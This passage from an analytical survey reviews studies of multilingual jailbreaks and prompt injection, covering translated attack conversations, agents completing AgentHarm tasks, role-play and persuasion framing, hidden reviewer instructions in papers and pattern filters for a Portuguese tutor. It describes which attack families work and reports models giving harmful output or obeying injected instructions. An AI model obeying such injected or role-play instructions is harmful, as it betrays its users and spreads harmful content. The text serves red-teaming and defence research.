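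The two methods measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Aswal and Jaiswal estimated each word's contribution to a refusal. Banerjee and colleagues estimated its contribution to the reply the model gave, which was harmless in English and harmful in the mixed-language version. The same words may matter less to a harmful answer than to a refusal, so their loss of influence could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. A causal test would restore the words' influence in the mixed-language version and check whether the refusal returned.

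### Conversations that had already worked in English

Marx and Dunaiski tested conversations as well as single translated messages. They began with a published set of 537 English conversations in which human testers had obtained harmful content, and used Google Translate to translate these into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They kept the 55 conversations whose translations scored highest on their quality measures, then sent the messages one by one to seven commercial models, without adapting them to the models' replies.

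English had the highest average success rate, at 72.7%, followed by Afrikaans at 69.4%, Kiswahili at 62.3%, isiZulu at 49.1% and isiXhosa at 45.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant model overall, but it still gave harmful replies in 52.7% of the English conversations, 60.0% of the Afrikaans ones and 21.8% of the isiXhosa ones.

These rates are far higher than those for single translated messages, where no model exceeded 17.4%. But the two tests used different requests, and the conversations, unlike the single messages, had been chosen because they had succeeded before, so the gap overstates the effect of using a conversation.

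The selection also favours English because human testers developed each conversation in English and adapted it to a model's English replies. Translation could easily weaken wording that worked in English, much as English jailbreak tactics seem to have been less effective in Korean in *ROK-FORTRESS*. A fairer comparison would include conversations that native speakers developed in isiZulu and that were then translated into English.

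### Whether translation quality decides success

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. In isiXhosa and isiZulu, the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies more often, which suggests they had trouble understanding the messages. Success rates also correlated strongly with three measures of translation quality (coefficients from 0.87 to 0.92).

The correlations cannot separate the effect of translation quality from that of the amount of available text, because both rank the languages in the same order. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up about 0.0095% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, compared with 0.0011% for isiZulu and 0.0007% for isiXhosa. Across the four languages, the correlation between these shares and the average success rates is 0.96. The models may understand isiXhosa and isiZulu less well even when the translation is good.

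The stronger evidence comes from a second experiment with native speakers. Each tester received a machine-translated opening message, corrected the translation and sent it to GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok in turn. The testers then continued each conversation themselves for up to ten messages, adapting to each reply and stopping when they judged one harmful. Three people tested each language except Kiswahili, which had one tester.

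Marx and Dunaiski report that the overall success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The 59.8% is the plain average of the five languages. The plain average for the human testers is 72.1%, so comparing plain averages gives a rise of about 12 points instead of 16. The last column below shows each rise as a share of the gap between the starting rate and 100%.

| Language | Fixed script | Human testers | Rise in points | Share of room used |
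|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 56% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 65% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | 3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 25% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 23% |

The English result is the most informative. English conversations needed no translation, but human testers still raised the success rate by 15.3 points, more than in any other language except Afrikaans. If better translation had driven the gains, they should have been largest in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the machine translations scored worst. Both languages gained less than English, even though their success rates started lower.

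Much of the increase probably came from the testers' freedom to adapt. After a refusal, they could rephrase the question or try another approach, which a fixed script cannot do. Testers also varied widely in skill. Individual success rates in isiZulu ranged from 29% to 79%, and the least successful tester did worse than the machine-translated script. If translation quality decided the outcome, native speakers correcting the same kind of text should have had more similar results.

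Other differences between the experiments affect the comparison. The averages for the fixed scripts cover all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the human testers did not test. The testers judged success themselves and could stop at the first harmful reply. The Kiswahili result comes from one person and ten starting conversations, each tried on three models.

Yoo and colleagues test translation quality more cleanly, although only for mixed-language requests. They also built their mixtures from machine translations and sent both the human and machine versions to the same six models. Attacks using human translations succeeded more often on five models, by 2 to 8 points, and almost equally often on Claude 3 Sonnet. But most models understood the human versions less well. Yoo and colleagues suggest that human translators used slang and jargon that hid the harmful aim, while the machine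 translations were more direct.

A poor translation may lose an attack's meaning, as Marx and Dunaiski propose, while a natural one may be harder to recognise as harmful. To measure either effect in conversations, researchers would need to compare human and machine translations of the same fixed script. They could then let testers adapt their messages in a separate condition.

### Agents that complete tasks over several turns

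An agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as those for searching the web, saving a file or sending a message. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would complete illicit tasks in conversations of several turns in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. An automated attacker divided each task into stages and adapted its messages to the agent's replies. It could try up to ten plans per task, each with up to ten turns.

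The 176 test prompts came from 44 kinds of harmful task in AgentHarm, an existing benchmark. An attack succeeded if the agent completed every stage of a plan. The table gives the success rates for the three models tested in all seven languages.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.2% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Chinese | 85.2% | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| French | 89.2% | 50.6% | 64.2% |
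| Ukrainian | 84.7% | 50.6% | 65.9% |
| Hindi | 83.0% | 52.8% | 65.3% |
| Urdu | 88.6% | 46.6% | 68.8% |
| Telugu | 80.1% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| Success in at least one language | 98.9% | 77.3% | 81.8% |

Talokar and colleagues conclude that languages other than English do not consistently make attacks more successful. Attacks in English had the lowest success rate for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but the differences were small and did not follow resource level. Telugu, one of the two lowest-resource languages in the test, had a lower success rate than French for all three models.

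The researchers also estimated hazard ratios to allow for differences between tasks. Each ratio compares the chance that the next plan succeeds, after the earlier ones have failed, with the same chance in English on the same task. A ratio above 1 means the agent is easier to attack in that language than in English. The ratios were significantly above 1 for Gemini in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and significantly below 1 for Qwen in Hindi and Telugu. None of GPT-5.1's ratios differed significantly from 1.

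Qwen's lower rates in Hindi and Telugu appear to reflect errors in tool use rather than better safeguards. It often called the appropriate tools but used them imperfectly, so it did not achieve the attacker's aim. A separate score for how much of the harmful task the agent carried out was slightly higher in both languages than in English.

The three models scored between 70% and 79% on harmless single-message tasks in every language, so poor general ability does not explain the overall similarity between languages. Writing the attack plans in French, Hindi or Telugu instead of English changed scores on harmful tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points.

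The tasks differ from Marx and Dunaiski's in ways that should make language matter less. A chatbot attack succeeds when the model writes harmful text, so it can fail if the model's isiZulu is garbled. An agent has to carry out actions, and the result, such as a saved file, is the same whether the user asked for it in Telugu or English. The tools' results also help to show whether the agent has understood the request. The attacker could keep names and technical details in English within a Telugu or Hindi message, so translation was less likely to damage them.

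The attacks also differed, in that Talokar and colleagues' attacker adapted its messages in every language, while Marx and Dunaiski's main test replayed scripts that had worked in English. The agent results suggest that changing the language has little effect on average when models handle the languages about equally well and the attacker can adapt. They do not show that isiXhosa or isiZulu would match English in the same test, because English is the only language the two studies share.

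An attacker who can use any of the languages still has an advantage. Against GPT-5.1, 77.3% of the prompts succeeded in at least one language, compared with 52.8% in Hindi, the most successful single language. But this attacker could try up to 70 plans instead of ten, which may explain some of the gain. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been about 99%, so many prompts that failed in one language must also have failed in the others.

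## Scenario-based changes: role-play, fiction and persuasion

A scenario-based change, such as a role, a story or a social appeal, gives the model a different account of who is asking or why. An attacker can build up this pretence over several turns of a conversation or set it up in a single message.

A bakery might tell its chatbot to keep the sourdough recipe secret, and a user might then ask for a story in which the baker teaches the recipe to an apprentice. If the story contains the real quantities and steps, any reader can bake the loaf, just as they could from a direct answer. If the story describes only the heat of the oven and the baker's mood, the recipe stays secret. The chatbot's decision to answer therefore has to depend on what a reader could do with the reply, whatever the stated purpose.

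A user might instead claim to be the bakery's new apprentice. That would be a good reason to share the recipe if it were true, but the chatbot cannot check it. Refusing every request that comes with a story or a stated reason would block these attacks, but it would also make a model useless to novelists, teachers and real apprentices.

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) distinguish three forms of pretence. In role-play, the model acts as a particular person or as an AI without rules. Benign context framing presents the request as research, training or a game, and fictional framing puts it in a story or joke. They treat persuasion as a separate family and suggest it works because models have learned patterns of social influence from human dialogue.

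Translation could weaken these attacks, because a role or an appeal may lose its tone and plausibility in another language. It could also make them more effective, because a safeguard trained to detect them in English may not detect them in other languages.

### Translated attacks in Mexican Spanish

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared the same attacks in US English and Mexican Spanish. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers had written the 363 scenarios in English for an earlier study. Each scenario had a text-only version and one with an image. Role-play was the main strategy in 127 scenarios, and persuasion or strategic framing in 62. The rest mostly told the model not to refuse, told it to ignore its instructions, supplied the start of an answer, or added distracting noise.

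Two native speakers translated the scenarios into Spanish and a third checked the translations. The researchers sent both versions to four commercial models that accept text and images. Nine American raters then scored every English reply for harm from 1 to 5, and nine Mexican raters scored every Spanish reply, giving 52,272 ratings in all. Any rating above 1 counted as a success, including "mildly harmful".

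| Model | English, all | Spanish, all | English, text only | Spanish, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | 55.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | 30.5% | 36.4% |
| Average | 27.8% | 22.6% | 28.8% | 23.1% |

Most of the overall drop came from Pixtral. Claude hardly changed, and attacks on Qwen succeeded more often in Spanish, making it the most vulnerable of the four models in that language. The change in ranking is better supported than the rise, because the same people rated all the models within each language, so a strict or lenient panel would not easily reverse their order. Ford and colleagues estimated how the severity of Qwen's replies changed between languages, and the range of plausible values was consistent with no change.

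### How much force role-play lost

Ford and colleagues report the effect of each technique as an odds ratio. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 20% success rate gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to 0.5, or a success rate of 33%.

The table compares each technique with added noise in the same language. The last column divides the Spanish ratio by the English one.

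| Technique | English | Spanish | Spanish ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3.21 | 1.46 | 0.45 |
| Supplying the start of an answer | 2.10 | 1.17 | 0.56 |
| Persuasion or strategic framing | 1.74 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The figures in the last column match the change in each technique's advantage over noise, so they depend partly on how often noisy requests succeeded in each language. Ford and colleagues present them as the loss of effectiveness in Spanish, with role-play losing the most. If noisy requests succeeded 20% of the time in both languages, role-play would succeed about 44% of the time in English and 27% in Spanish. But if noisy requests succeeded 20% of the time in English and 36% in Spanish, role-play would succeed about 45% of the time in Spanish and would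 have lost no effectiveness.

Role-play probably became less effective, because it was the largest group of scenarios and overall success fell. The size of the drop is unknown without raw success rates for each technique. The comparison with noise also uses only 33 noisy scenarios.

Role-play weakened somewhat more than the other four techniques after translation into Spanish. Its odds advantage over them shrank by between 13% and 26%, but its estimated effect was still the highest of the five.

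### The claim of mechanistic evidence

Ford and colleagues describe their results as the first mechanistic evidence that language-based and image-based attacks exploit separate failures. They argue that safety training relies on English feedback and so makes models sensitive to English rhetoric, while harmful images depend less on language. In their analysis, harmful images became more effective in Spanish as verbal techniques became less effective.

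Ford and colleagues, however, observed only the prompts and the replies, and they list as a limitation that such behavioural differences cannot be attributed to particular training or tuning mechanisms. To get evidence about a mechanism, researchers would have to measure or change something inside the model, as others have done with the refusal direction.

This explanation could also predict the opposite result. If safety training taught a model to recognise manipulative role-play only in English, Spanish role-play should get past it more easily. The explanation accounts for a drop in attack success only if the model's willingness to go along with role-play depends on English more than its ability to resist does. The experiment did not measure the two separately.

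Like the estimates for role-play, the reported gain for harmful images is only relative, in this case to images that contain text. Averaged over the four models, the success rate of all prompts with images fell in Spanish from 26.7% to 22.0%, almost as much as the rate for text-only prompts.

A simpler explanation is that translation made the attacks less effective because the red-teamers had worded them for English, as seems to have happened with the Korean versions in *ROK-FORTRESS*. The translators did not adapt the scenarios to Mexican culture. Ford and colleagues argue that a cultural mismatch should have weakened image attacks just as much, but attacks that rely on a picture depend less on wording, so translation would weaken them less.

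Each language had separate raters, which adds another uncertainty. General leniency among the Mexican raters could not explain why Qwen's results moved in the other direction. But the two panels may have judged some kinds of reply differently, such as those in which a fictional character mentions a dangerous detail. Bilingual raters scoring replies in both languages could help to settle this.

### Persuasion in four Indian languages

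Ford and colleagues did not test the plain requests without an attack, so their results do not show how much a scenario adds in Spanish. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for persuasion in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. GPT-5.1 rewrote 300 harmful English questions using six techniques, and Google Translate translated the rewrites. The main test covered five downloadable models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each reply on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

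The six techniques were:

- logical appeal, which presents a reasoned case for the request
- authority endorsement, which cites experts or institutions
- misrepresentation, which presents the request as harmless, creative or academic
- anchoring, which opens with a neutral statement that influences how the model reads the rest
- priming, which uses contextual cues to encourage cooperation
- confirmation bias, which asks the model to confirm something the user claims to believe.

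For three of the models, Mondal and colleagues measured the gain from persuasive requests over plain questions in the same languages. The plain rates below are the rates for persuasive requests minus that gain. The last column shows the gain as a share of the difference between the plain rate and 100%.

| Model | Plain | Persuasive | Gain in points | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 42.3% | 73.9% | 31.6 | 55% |
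| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 77.7% | 39.1 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 69.1% | 11.0 | 26% |

Mondal and colleagues attribute Llama's small gain to its high attack success rate without persuasion, which left less room for an increase. This can explain only part of the difference, because Llama's gain was also the smallest as a share of the available room. Gains for Gemma and Qwen often exceeded 60 points for illegal activity, malware and physical harm. Persuasion sometimes lowered the success rate against Llama in political, economic and financial categories.

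Persuasion may not account for all of these gains. GPT-5.1 had instructions to set requests in familiar Indian social contexts and make them slightly more detailed, so the rewrites combined persuasion with some local adaptation. In the one example published for all six techniques, the user's plain question is how to avoid being caught doing something illegal. In several of the rewrites, the user instead asks how other people avoid being caught, supposedly for research or prevention. A general answer might satisfy such a request without being much use to someone planning the act.

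In a sample of 400 replies, the Gemini judge also counted slightly more successful attacks than human annotators did (73% versus 67%). This difference is too small to explain gains of more than 30 points.

### Which appeals worked in which language

The table gives the success rate of each technique, averaged over all five models.

| Technique | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Punjabi | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
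| Authority endorsement | 76.1% | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| Logical appeal | 75.7% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 76.7% | 66.2% | 68.4% | 59.2% | 73.8% |
| Anchoring | 73.4% | 65.7% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 66.5% |
| Priming | 70.4% | 66.1% | 66.4% | 56.1% | 64.6% |
| Confirmation bias | 61.7% | 56.9% | 58.9% | 51.7% | 57.2% |

Confirmation bias was the least effective technique in every language. Authority endorsement was the most effective in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi but ranked fifth in English. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the best technique depends on the language.

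The English averages only weakly support that conclusion. Each model received 30 requests for each combination of technique and harm category, so the success rates should be multiples of one thirtieth. The English rates for Sarvam-M and Llama-3-Nanda-10B are not, so they may come from a different set or number of requests. For the other three models, authority endorsement succeeded 79.3% of the time in English and 77.3% in the Indian languages, so it no longer appears weaker in English.

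Persuasive requests also succeeded against larger models, but less often. In the four Indian languages, persuasive requests about physical harm succeeded 46.8% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B and 46.1% against GPT-4o mini, compared with 75% to 83% against Gemma, Qwen and the smaller Llama. Mondal and colleagues did not report success rates for the two larger models without persuasion, so its effect on them is unknown.

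### Weak Punjabi or stronger safeguards

Punjabi had the lowest average success rate of the four Indian languages. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the models write Punjabi less well, so their Punjabi answers are less likely to contain usable harmful details. This explanation fits a separate comparison, in which Gemini ranked Qwen's replies to the same requests in all four languages and placed the Punjabi one as least harmful about 95% of the time.

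To test the idea, the researchers instructed a model to reply in English whatever the language of the request, and gave it Punjabi requests about illegal activity. The published rates without the instruction match those of Gemma3-4B. With the instruction, the success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. Every technique became more effective, although confirmation bias and logical appeal gained only about 3 percentage points each.

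In the same category, persuasive English requests succeeded against Gemma 88.9% of the time, so requiring English replies closed about two thirds of the gap between Punjabi and English. This suggests that much of Gemma's apparent safety in Punjabi came from its weaker writing in that language, although the test covered only one model and 180 requests. The added instruction was also in English, so it changed the language of the prompt as well as the reply. The judge may also have recognised harmful details more easily in English.

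Some low rates reflect safe responses rather than poor writing. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a model built mainly for Hindi and English, gave harmful answers to 68.3% of persuasive requests in Hindi, 26.1% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. It clearly refused or safely redirected 15.0% of the requests in Hindi, 59.5% in Bengali and 55.0% in Punjabi. Further training in Hindi may have weakened the original model's safeguards most in that language.

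### An exercise with an Italian model

Tests that use translated attacks may underestimate what people can do when they write in the language themselves. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. Each student had a two-hour session. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with an average of about three attacking messages per conversation.

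The nine tasks included getting harmful information or biased statements from the model and making it reveal a hidden word or part of its instructions. The students succeeded in 185 conversations, or 13.6%. The researchers labelled the techniques by hand, and many conversations had more than one label, so the rows below overlap.

| Technique family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
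| Role-play, benign framing and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Planting examples or false premises | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Claiming special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Ready-made automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
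| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Role-play and fiction appeared in just over half of the conversations. In most of the role-play, users asked Minerva to act as a different kind of AI. Benign framing was the only single technique that succeeded at least once in each of the nine tasks.

Conversations with role-play, benign framing or fiction succeeded more than twice as often as those with no technique. Their advantage over other attacks was much smaller. They succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% (80 of 668) for conversations without any of these scenarios. Persuasion had an even smaller advantage, at 14.4% compared with 13.4% for conversations without it.

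These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a scenario, because the students chose their own techniques and could combine them. Tasks also varied in difficulty. Students succeeded almost half the time when trying to break an arbitrary restriction, so a technique they used often for that task would look more effective than it was. The exercise had no English version, so the rates cannot show whether Italian made Minerva easier to attack.

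Role-play is popular but does not necessarily produce the most harmful output. *JailNewsBench* (2026), a multilingual test of whether models will write fake news, compares role-play with four other attacks, including a research pretext. An attack called system override generally produced the most harmful articles. Overloading the prompt with context succeeded relatively often but produced less harmful articles, possibly because the extra text confused the models.

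### Why framing can weaken in translation and still work

The Spanish and Indian results use different baselines. Ford and colleagues compared translated attacks with the same attacks in English, while Mondal and colleagues compared persuasive requests with plain ones in the same language. Adding a scenario to a plain request in another language can greatly raise its success rate, but still by less than it would in English.

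Persuasion raised the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 27% to about 67% in English, but only from about 58% to 69% in the Indian languages. The translated persuasive prompts added less because plain requests in those languages already succeeded so often. Persuasion also nearly removed the difference between languages, much as adding an English jailbreak instruction did for ChatGPT in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

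A high success rate for plain requests is a less likely explanation for the drop in Spanish. Spanish is a high-resource language, and the commercial models that Ford and colleagues tested probably refuse most plain Spanish requests. If so, the attacks had plenty of room to raise the success rate, and the loss of English wording is a more plausible cause of the drop.

The kinds of appeal differed too. Many of Mondal and colleagues' requests depend on an explicit reason, such as a supposed research project, which a translation can preserve almost intact. Role-play may depend more on voice and idiom. Ford and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this, since role-play lost more than persuasion relative to noise, but the ranges of plausible values overlap (0.36 to 0.56 for role-play and 0.46 to 0.74 for persuasion).

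An experiment could separate these explanations by testing plain and framed versions of each request in both English and Spanish. Writers in each language would create half of the scenarios, and translators would translate them into the other. If scenarios written in Spanish also became less effective in English, translation would be the likely cause. If role-play were still less effective in Spanish regardless of the original language, the models would be the more likely cause.

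## Prompt injection in languages other than English

Results on jailbreaks do not carry over directly to prompt injection, because an injected instruction may be harmless. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about bread that contains a hidden instruction to recommend one bakery's rye loaf. The recommendation is harmless, but an assistant that makes it has failed, because it followed the page's instruction instead of the user's.

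Refusal training offers little protection against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they look legitimate to it. Weak refusals in Zulu or Bengali therefore help jailbreaks but don't predict whether an injection in those languages will work. Both attacks need the model to understand the text, so poor knowledge of a language might even make injections in it less effective. Shi and colleagues found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, but they warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security.

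Models can follow injections that they're able to recognise. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models tasks on web pages that contained injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack in a separate classification test.

### Instruction, document and mismatch

An experimenter can change the language of the injected instruction, the language of the document around it, or both. Changing only one creates a mismatch, which may itself affect the attack's success rate. The table gives invented success rates for an attack affected only by the mismatch.

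| | English document | Portuguese document |
|---|---|---|
| English instruction | 50% | 40% |
| Portuguese instruction | 40% | 50% |

Averaged over documents in both languages, English and Portuguese instructions each succeed 45% of the time. But a researcher who used only English documents would see English instructions succeed 50% of the time and Portuguese ones 40%, and might conclude that Portuguese instructions are weaker. Separating the effects requires testing all four combinations of instruction and document language, but the controlled document experiments described below vary only the instruction language.

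Mismatches are common on real websites. Most of the 38,675 injections in Chen and colleagues' collection come from live pages that a browsing agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. In 24.4% of cases, the injection and the page had no language in common, and the most frequent mismatch was an English injection on a page in another language. The collection may overstate the share of English, because it began with pages flagged by an automated classifier or a list of text patterns, which may have missed more injections in other languages. None of the controlled experiments below tests an English instruction in a document in another language.

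Attackers who speak other languages also use English. According to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article on the Dutch university news site Cursor, the Japanese news organisation Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Their authors often worked in Japan or South Korea, and many seem to have copied the same English text.

### Translating an instruction found in English

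Google DeepMind's test of Gemini used an assistant that could read a user's email and call other tools. The conversation contained a fictional passport number, and a planted email tried to make the assistant send that number to the attacker. An attack succeeded if the model produced the tool call that would send the number. An automated search generated English attack texts against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, and the researchers translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese.

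Translation lowered the success rate for 74% of the texts, especially those that had worked best in English. Some of the weaker texts became more effective, with the largest gains in Chinese. Shi and colleagues present these results as a baseline, not a systematic study of other languages.

As with the Korean versions in *ROK-FORTRESS*, translation may simply have spoiled wording tuned for English. Texts that rarely worked in English also had little room to get worse. Paraphrasing the texts in English would show how much of the drop came from new wording rather than the new language. Running the search separately in each language would better show what an attacker who writes Chinese could achieve.

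Replaying fixed texts can also greatly understate the risk. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection against seven agents, the attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. When an automated attacker revised the texts in response to each agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, the attacks succeeded on 31% to 95%. The failure of a translated text is therefore weak evidence that a model resists injections in that language.

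### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid an instruction in 484 papers accepted by a machine learning conference. The instruction, in white text on the first page, told the reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. They machine-translated the English instruction into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. Llama 3, a downloadable model, then scored each version of each paper out of ten and chose one of six decisions, from strong reject to strong accept.

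The table compares each version with the model's review of the original paper. The percentages are shares of all 484 papers.

| Language of the instruction | Average change in score | Decision changed | Decision became harsher | Moved from accept to strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 88.0% | 22.1% |
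| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 19.8% | 0% |

The English figure in the last column looks low only because Llama had initially accepted just over half of the papers. Nearly all of the accepted papers changed from accept to strong reject.

The Arabic text changed more than a third of the review decisions, but it doesn't seem to have pushed them in either direction. The changes were split fairly evenly between harsher and more lenient decisions, and the average score hardly moved. Adding a harmless Arabic sentence to the same papers would show whether the instruction had any effect beyond that of unexpected text.

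Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that Llama follows instructions less reliably in Arabic. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving Llama the same instruction directly, in a user prompt. Llama may also not have received a readable instruction. The researchers extracted each paper's text from a PDF, which can put Arabic letters in the wrong order because Arabic runs from right to left.

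### Commands and keywords in eight languages

Another experiment suggests that the weak result for Arabic is not general. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, asked two downloadable models to rate how relevant a passage was to a search query. They inserted text in one of eight languages to raise the rating. The text was either an instruction to the model or only a phrase from the query, as if someone had added "how to store sourdough" to a passage about bicycles.

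The table gives the share of ratings that were too high compared with human judgments.

| Language of the added text | GPT-OSS-20B, instruction | GPT-OSS-20B, query phrase | Qwen3-32B, instruction | Qwen3-32B, query phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 27% | 54% | 38% |
| Russian | 38% | 30% | 62% | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 31% | 54% | 36% |
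| Hebrew | 28% | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| Arabic | 25% | 28% | 50% | 35% |
| Thai | 22% | 30% | 43% | 35% |
| Irish | 21% | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 26% | 35% | 30% |

An instruction's effect depended heavily on its language and the model. Arabic instructions barely affected GPT-OSS but nearly doubled Qwen's rate of inflated ratings. English was by far the most effective language against GPT-OSS, while Russian was the most effective against Qwen.

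Injected instructions in Irish and Swahili, which have much less text available than the other languages, were among the least effective in both models. This is nearly the reverse of the usual pattern for jailbreaks, which often succeed more when translated into low-resource languages. It fits the idea that an injection works only if the model can carry out the instruction, although two models and a single task are not enough to establish a rule.

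The language of a copied phrase mattered much less than the language of an instruction. GPT-OSS gave inflated ratings 25% to 31% of the time with phrases, compared with 18% to 69% with instructions. Swahili phrases raised its rate slightly, but Swahili instructions did not. The model may have understood the Swahili instruction but not treated it as a command. Matching a few words to a query may also be easier than understanding and following an instruction.

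Differences of a few points are uncertain because Vo and colleagues give inconsistent baselines. Elsewhere in the paper, the rates for passages without added text are 19% and 23%, each 3 points lower than in the table.

### Changing the language of the user's request

Attack success also varies with the user's language. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated agent tasks into 11 languages, including German, Arabic, Korean and Hindi, but left the tools and data in English. The tasks include 400 from an existing security benchmark that covers injected instructions among other attacks. With GPT-5-mini as the agent's model, the attack success rate was 32.7% in English and averaged 47.3% in the other languages. With the older Qwen-2, the rate was 8.8 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English.

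Hofman and colleagues do not make clear which text changed language in the security tasks. They say in one place that they preserved the adversarial prompts exactly, and in another that directly translated attacks caused the failures. If the attack text stayed in English, a user's request in Korean may have had less influence than the conflicting English instruction. If the attack text was also in Korean, the agent may have been worse at recognising it as an attack. The two explanations call for different remedies, but the overall rise of 14.6 points is little evidence of the cause.

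A further test suggests that changes in wording were partly responsible. When Hofman and colleagues translated the inputs back into English before the agent read them, the average success rate fell from 47.3% to 40.4%, about halfway to the English rate. The remaining 7.7-point gap more likely reflects wording that changed during the two rounds of translation, because the agent was now reading English. The researchers instead attribute it to deeper limits on how agents reason across languages.

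Talokar and colleagues, by contrast, found little average difference between languages when users gave agents harmful tasks. Their attacker adapted its messages to each reply, whereas the *MAPS* attacks were fixed, which may explain why the results differ.

### Pattern rules in English and Portuguese

Some differences between languages come from filters outside the model. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested defences for a programming tutor used in Brazil. The attackers are students who type instructions to make the tutor give them a complete solution instead of hints. This is direct injection, and the code they want is harmless.

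The main defence searched each message for 30 word patterns in English or Portuguese and also checked its structure and formatting. The test contained 369 synthetic attacks. The table gives the share that got past the defence.

| Type of attack | English | Brazilian Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the tutor a new role | 0% | 100% |
| Cancelling its instructions | 0% | 55.6% |
| Building up over several turns | 52.0% | 100% |
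| Asking for its hidden instructions | 52.9% | 100% |
| Requesting a particular output format | 0% | 43.3% |
| Disguised or encoded text | 60.0% | 41.7% |
| All attacks | 25.1% | 73.5% |

Portuguese attacks did better than English ones in every group except disguised text. Disguises also hid English attacks from the patterns, which may be why Portuguese had no advantage there.

Maiorano gives three reasons for the overall gap of 48.3 percentage points:

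- 34% of the Portuguese attack patterns had no matching rule.
- 12% of the Portuguese attacks that got through used accented letters that defeated the matching.
- 22% of the Portuguese samples were literal translations of English attacks whose phrasing did not fit the rules.

These percentages have different denominators, so their sum is not the share of the gap that the rules explain. The overall rates imply that 52 of 207 English attacks and 119 of 162 Portuguese attacks succeeded. Accented letters would therefore account for about 14 successful attacks, or 9 percentage points of the gap. If "patterns" means individual attacks, missing rules could account for up to 34 points, but only if every attack without a rule succeeded for that reason.

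Another filter, NeMo Guardrails, used the language model GPT-4.1 to judge each message. In its most permissive setting, it let through 2.4% of the same attacks, or nine of them, without blocking any legitimate questions. Even if all nine were in Portuguese, that would be less than 6% of the Portuguese attacks. Almost all of the 48-point gap therefore comes from the rule-based defence, not from Portuguese attacks being inherently harder to recognise. GPT-4.1 probably reads Portuguese well, so a filter using a language model might not do as well in every language.

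The gap also did not make the tutor less safe in Portuguese. Maiorano sent all 171 attacks that had passed the filter to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's safeguards blocked 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automated check found that none produced even part of a solution, though it could have missed subtle hints. The 73.5% is therefore the filter's failure rate, not the attack success rate against the whole system.

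### Missing evidence by kind of change

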